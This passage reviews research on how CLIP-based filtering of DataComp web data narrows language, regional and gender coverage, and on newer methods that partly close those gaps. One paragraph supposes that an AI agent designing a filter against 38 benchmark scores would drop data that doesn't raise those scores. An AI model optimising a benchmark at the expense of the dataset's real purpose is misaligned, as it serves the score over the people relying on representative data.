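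Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect of filtering on a 12.8-million-pair sample of DataComp's unfiltered pool. They used a standard filter that keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. It kept 48% of the pairs with English text. Since English made up 35.5% of the pool, the filter must have kept only about 20% of the other pairs, raising English to about 57% of what was left. Languages that were already rare tended to lose the largest share.

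Some of the loss seems to depend on place as well as language. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains passed less often than pairs from Western ones. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the differences were smaller and didn't always appear.

The filter also changed which people the dataset shows. In about 11,000 images with a single face, face-analysis software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" were less likely to pass than those with other identity terms. The software makes mistakes, and the filter may be reacting to differences in caption style between websites, but the dataset is less representative in either case.

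Wang and colleagues separated the effect of CLIP filtering from that of language by comparing 5 billion filtered English pairs with 5 billion random English pairs. The filtered set did better on standard Western tests but worse on cultural diversity. A filter they trained on multilingual web data also did worse than the random sample on cultural diversity, so replacing CLIP with a multilingual filter may not be enough.

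Selecting web data for similarity to ImageNet can narrow it further. *HyperCLIP* (2024) was trained only on images with English captions that contained a word from ImageNet's full list of categories. A model partly trained on ImageNet then scored the remaining pairs as a second filter. A picture of a local dish with no entry in ImageNet could fail the first filter even with a good caption. Hong and colleagues audited only the CLIP filter, so their figures don't include losses of this kind.

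Researchers still use the top-30% filter as a standard of comparison. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent designs a filter for DataComp, revises it based on the trained model's score on 38 tests, and competes against the top-30% filter. An agent working this way has little reason to keep pictures that don't improve the score on any of those tests. The experiment also shows that datasets shrink even without filtering, since only 8.77 million of the pool's 12.8 million pairs were still available for download.

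### How far newer methods close the gaps

Progress is clearest in language. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compares Google's multilingual encoder with its predecessor on matching images with captions in 36 languages. For networks of the same size, the share of images matched to the right caption rose from 29.3% to 50.7%. ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 78.2%, so better multilingual performance need not lower accuracy on standard tests.

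This is limited evidence about coverage of places, though. Pouget and colleagues inspected that test's images and judged that tourists probably took most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images for the Arab world, 12 show cars. When they gave their models English versions of the captions, training on worldwide data brought no significant advantage, so the test mainly measures whether a model can read the captions.

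Builders can also change how often rare material appears in training. Seven rare languages together made up 0.8% of the training examples, and Wang and colleagues raised each one to 1%. Performance improved on those languages and on the cultural tests, but fell slightly on common languages. However, showing a model the same Maori pages more often doesn't add information that those pages lack.

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English pairs. When they used English pairs for the last sixth of training, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points better. The model trained on translated worldwide data throughout scored 49.5% on landmarks, so the English stage removed more than half of the gain over the English-only model.

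The largest reduction in the regional gap came from training on photographs taken to show homes around the world. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on part of Dollar Street. Accuracy on the rest of Dollar Street rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Much of the rise in accuracy probably came from learning how Dollar Street labels its pictures. The result on GeoDE is more convincing because the model had not trained on that dataset. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. Since the other layers did not change, their features must already have held much of the information needed to recognise these objects.
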